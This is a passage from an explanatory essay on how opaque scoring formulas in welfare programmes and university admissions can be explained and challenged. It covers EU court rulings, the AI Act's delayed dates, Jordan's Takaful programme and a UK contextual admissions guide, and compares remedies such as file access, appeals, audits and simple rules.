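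A welfare score with a fixed cut-off seems to meet this test easily, although the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law also protects the people affected. A percentile that an admissions officer reads alongside grades and essays is a harder case. The test concerns how much the score influences the officer, even if the university says that she makes the decision, and an officer with a few minutes for each file may rely on it heavily.

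### What counts as an explanation

The second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

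An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told the customer nothing new since. She sued again, and the judges appointed an expert to say what a proper answer would contain. The expert's list included:

- the customer's data
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
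- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so the customer could check whether the information she received was true.

The Court of Justice asked for less in February 2025, when it ruled that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a form she could understand. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough on its own.

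In the earlier example, the welfare agency could write, "Your score is 49 because our records show a car. Without the car it would be 41 and you would qualify." Most families would find this more useful than a formula, because they would know which fact to check. But they would learn only one weight, and the agency chooses which one. An agency that wanted to avoid an argument about the car could mention the number of rooms instead. A dishonest neighbour could also learn what to hide, so gaming is still a concern.

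The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied people access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was involved, and the court held that a country may not do this.

This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the reviewer. The data protection regulator in the German state of Hesse had found no fault with SCHUFA, and the authorities in Vienna had accepted an explanation that contradicted the result. It is also so slow that a pupil contesting a university's score could finish a degree elsewhere before getting an answer. The German woman complained to the regulator in October 2018 and got the European ruling in December 2023, after which her case went back to the German court.

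### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it determines who gets into a school or university, or if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers must test and document these systems, and institutions must tell people when they use one to make or help make a decision about them. If such a decision seriously harms someone, that person can also ask the institution for a clear explanation of the system's part in it.

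Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Not every AI system used in education counts as high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the right to an explanation is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so people probably cannot make much use of the right before December 2027.

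The Act may also miss many disadvantage scores. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people. It would almost certainly cover a model like the one behind Colombia's current Sisbén if a European government used it, but probably not an equally weighted average of six percentiles, even though a university can hide such an average just as easily. The GDPR applies to both kinds of score.

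Courts outside Europe have started to hear cases about secret code too. In 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the authorities had violated a legal scholar's right to public information by refusing to give him the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app. Although the case concerned an app, the ruling should also help Colombians who want to see how the Sisbén welfare formula works.

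### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan started a cash programme called Takaful in 2019 with support from the World Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the government agency in charge, chooses recipients. The agency first removes households that fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the official poverty line. It then ranks the remaining households, using 57 indicators to estimate their income and wealth. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

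The agency told Human Rights Watch what the indicators covered and how some of them worked. A family cannot qualify if it owns a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). Owning an older car or using more water or electricity makes a family less likely to qualify. But the agency refused to give the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing".

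Changes to the formula are a poor reason to keep it secret, since the agency could publish each version with its date. They are also a reason to disclose more, because a family that qualifies in 2021 but not in 2022 needs to know whether its own circumstances changed or the formula did.

Rejected families received a message saying they were "not among the poorest". One woman appealed online, and the agency upheld its decision without giving a reason. She suspected the problem was her marriage to an Egyptian. She may have been right, because the formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Her husband and four children were not citizens, so the agency treated her as living alone. Once Human Rights Watch learned of this rule, it could criticise it as discrimination against Jordanian women who marry foreigners.

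Secrecy also led applicants to make mistakes that may have harmed them. Several people said the online form rejected them if their expenses were higher than their income. The agency disputed this and said expenses could exceed income by about 20%. Ten applicants said they had raised the income or lowered the expenses they reported to get past the form. But the agency ranks a household by its reported income if that is higher than the formula's estimate. An unemployed man who reported 300 dinars a month to avoid an error message could therefore have made himself look too rich for help.

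Human Rights Watch showed two researchers at an AI research institute a technical description of the formula. According to the description, the method sorted households into 10 layers of 100 sub-layers each, giving 1,000 "readings". Neither researcher could tell what kind of algorithm this was, and one suspected that the technical language was meant to obscure it. An explanation like this can be as useless as being told "not among the poorest".

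Hiding the weights did not stop people from gaming the formula. In one poor village, residents guessed that cars counted against them and registered theirs in the names of friends and neighbours. A local activist said six or seven were registered in his name. Secrecy may have damaged trust. Of 14 people who doubted the selection process, nine thought that connections or corruption played a part. Human Rights Watch could not verify this, and people who cannot see the weights have no good way to find out.

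The agency said that only a newer car or a larger business excludes a household on its own, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty. According to the government, bank staff found in a simulation that the formula matched households' actual poverty well. The bank said it was helping the agency to refine the formula and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023.

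These replies deserve some weight. Human Rights Watch interviewed only 45 applicants, who were not a representative sample, so its interviews cannot show how often the formula is wrong. It also campaigns for replacing means tests with universal benefits. But outsiders cannot confirm the bank's simulation without the weights and the household survey behind it, both of which Human Rights Watch asked Jordan to publish. The survey alone would help, since journalists rebuilt Kenya's formula from survey data without the official weights.

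### What British applicants can find out

Many British applicants have been unable to tell whether a university would consider their background at all. Naomi Abayasekara, who led the project behind the July 2026 guide to contextual admissions, said practice in England varied so much between universities that some applicants who could have benefited missed out.

In its guide, Universities UK asks each university to publish which indicators it uses, how it weights them, and why they are valid signs of disadvantage. It also asks universities to put a short version on the UCAS website for each course, and to offer an online tool that tells people whether they might be eligible for a contextual offer. When a university makes such an offer, it should explain why the applicant qualified.

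If universities follow this advice, an English applicant will be able to check far more than an American could with Landscape. A university might, for example, publish a rule that lowers its offer by one grade for anyone who has received free school meals or who meets two of three other conditions. An applicant could then look up her postcode's deprivation rank, ask her school whether its records show that she received free meals, and work out before she applies whether she qualifies for the lower offer.

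However, the guide applies only to universities and colleges in England that have signed a voluntary code, and Universities UK expects them to start adapting their policies from the 2027 admissions cycle. The guide also recommends that universities explain their decisions to applicants who received a contextual offer, but does not extend this to those who just missed one. The applicants most likely to have been wronged by a mistake, such as a girl whose school never recorded her free meals, would therefore get no explanation.

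Universities UK also tells universities to explain eligibility without making applicants feel deficient. The worry is reasonable, but a contextual offer can have the opposite effect. Abayasekara quotes a Cambridge graduate who said her offer made her feel "seen" and more confident, although she didn't need the lower grades. This is one account from a set of success stories, so it is only weak evidence against the argument that disclosure stigmatises people.

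### What each remedy can fix

Letting people see their own files is the cheapest remedy. A person who can see the facts on her file will notice a wrong address or a car she no longer owns, but not that the formula treats people like her unfairly, because she can't see anyone else's file. Access also helps only if the explanation is specific enough to use. A reasonable test is whether the reader could name a fact that would change the result if it were wrong. SCHUFA's broad outline fails this test, as do the phrases "equal weighting" and "not among the poorest".

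An appeal can correct a mistake or bring in facts that the score leaves out, such as a debt or a recent bereavement. But it needs staff with the time and authority to change the result. Jordan's agency had received about 100,000 appeals by October 2022 and had 107 employees working on Takaful. If all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have handled about 934 in nine months, or roughly five every working day. The agency reported responding to 98% of the appeals, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. Many people also never appeal. In a 2020 survey of Takaful applicants, 75% did not know that they could complain about the registration process.

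An outside auditor can look for errors that individuals cannot see, without exposing trade secrets or other people's data. But audits measure errors better than they correct them. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 files contain a serious mistake. An auditor who checks 500 files at random will find about 10, and can estimate that the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. The other 1,990 or so families will still have the wrong score unless they can see their own files.

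The public also has to trust the auditor when an audit is confidential. The World Bank was evaluating Takaful's formula while helping to improve it, and it had lent Jordan much of the money for the programme. Its staff were therefore not outsiders, though they may well have been honest and competent. An independent auditor should at least be free to publish the error rates for different groups, even if the formula stays secret.

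A simple published rule needs much less policing because anyone can apply it, but it is less accurate. A rule with three conditions will treat some very different families alike, and people can plan around it more easily than around a formula with 57 indicators. Human Rights Watch would go further and pay benefits to everyone in a broad category, such as children or old people, so that nobody needs a poverty score. A consultancy estimated that a modest package of this kind would cost Jordan less than 1% of its national income in the first year and slightly more than 2% by 2035. Much of that money would go to families that are not poor, but a family would only have to prove a child's age, which is easy to check and hard to fake.

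For university admissions, a simple rule seems clearly best, because most of the useful facts are already in official records and a small loss of accuracy does little harm. A welfare agency that cannot afford universal benefits has a harder choice, since a cruder formula may leave more poor families with nothing. If the agency keeps a complex formula, it should show each family the facts on its file and which of them most affected its score, hire enough people to hear appeals, and let an outsider test the whole system.
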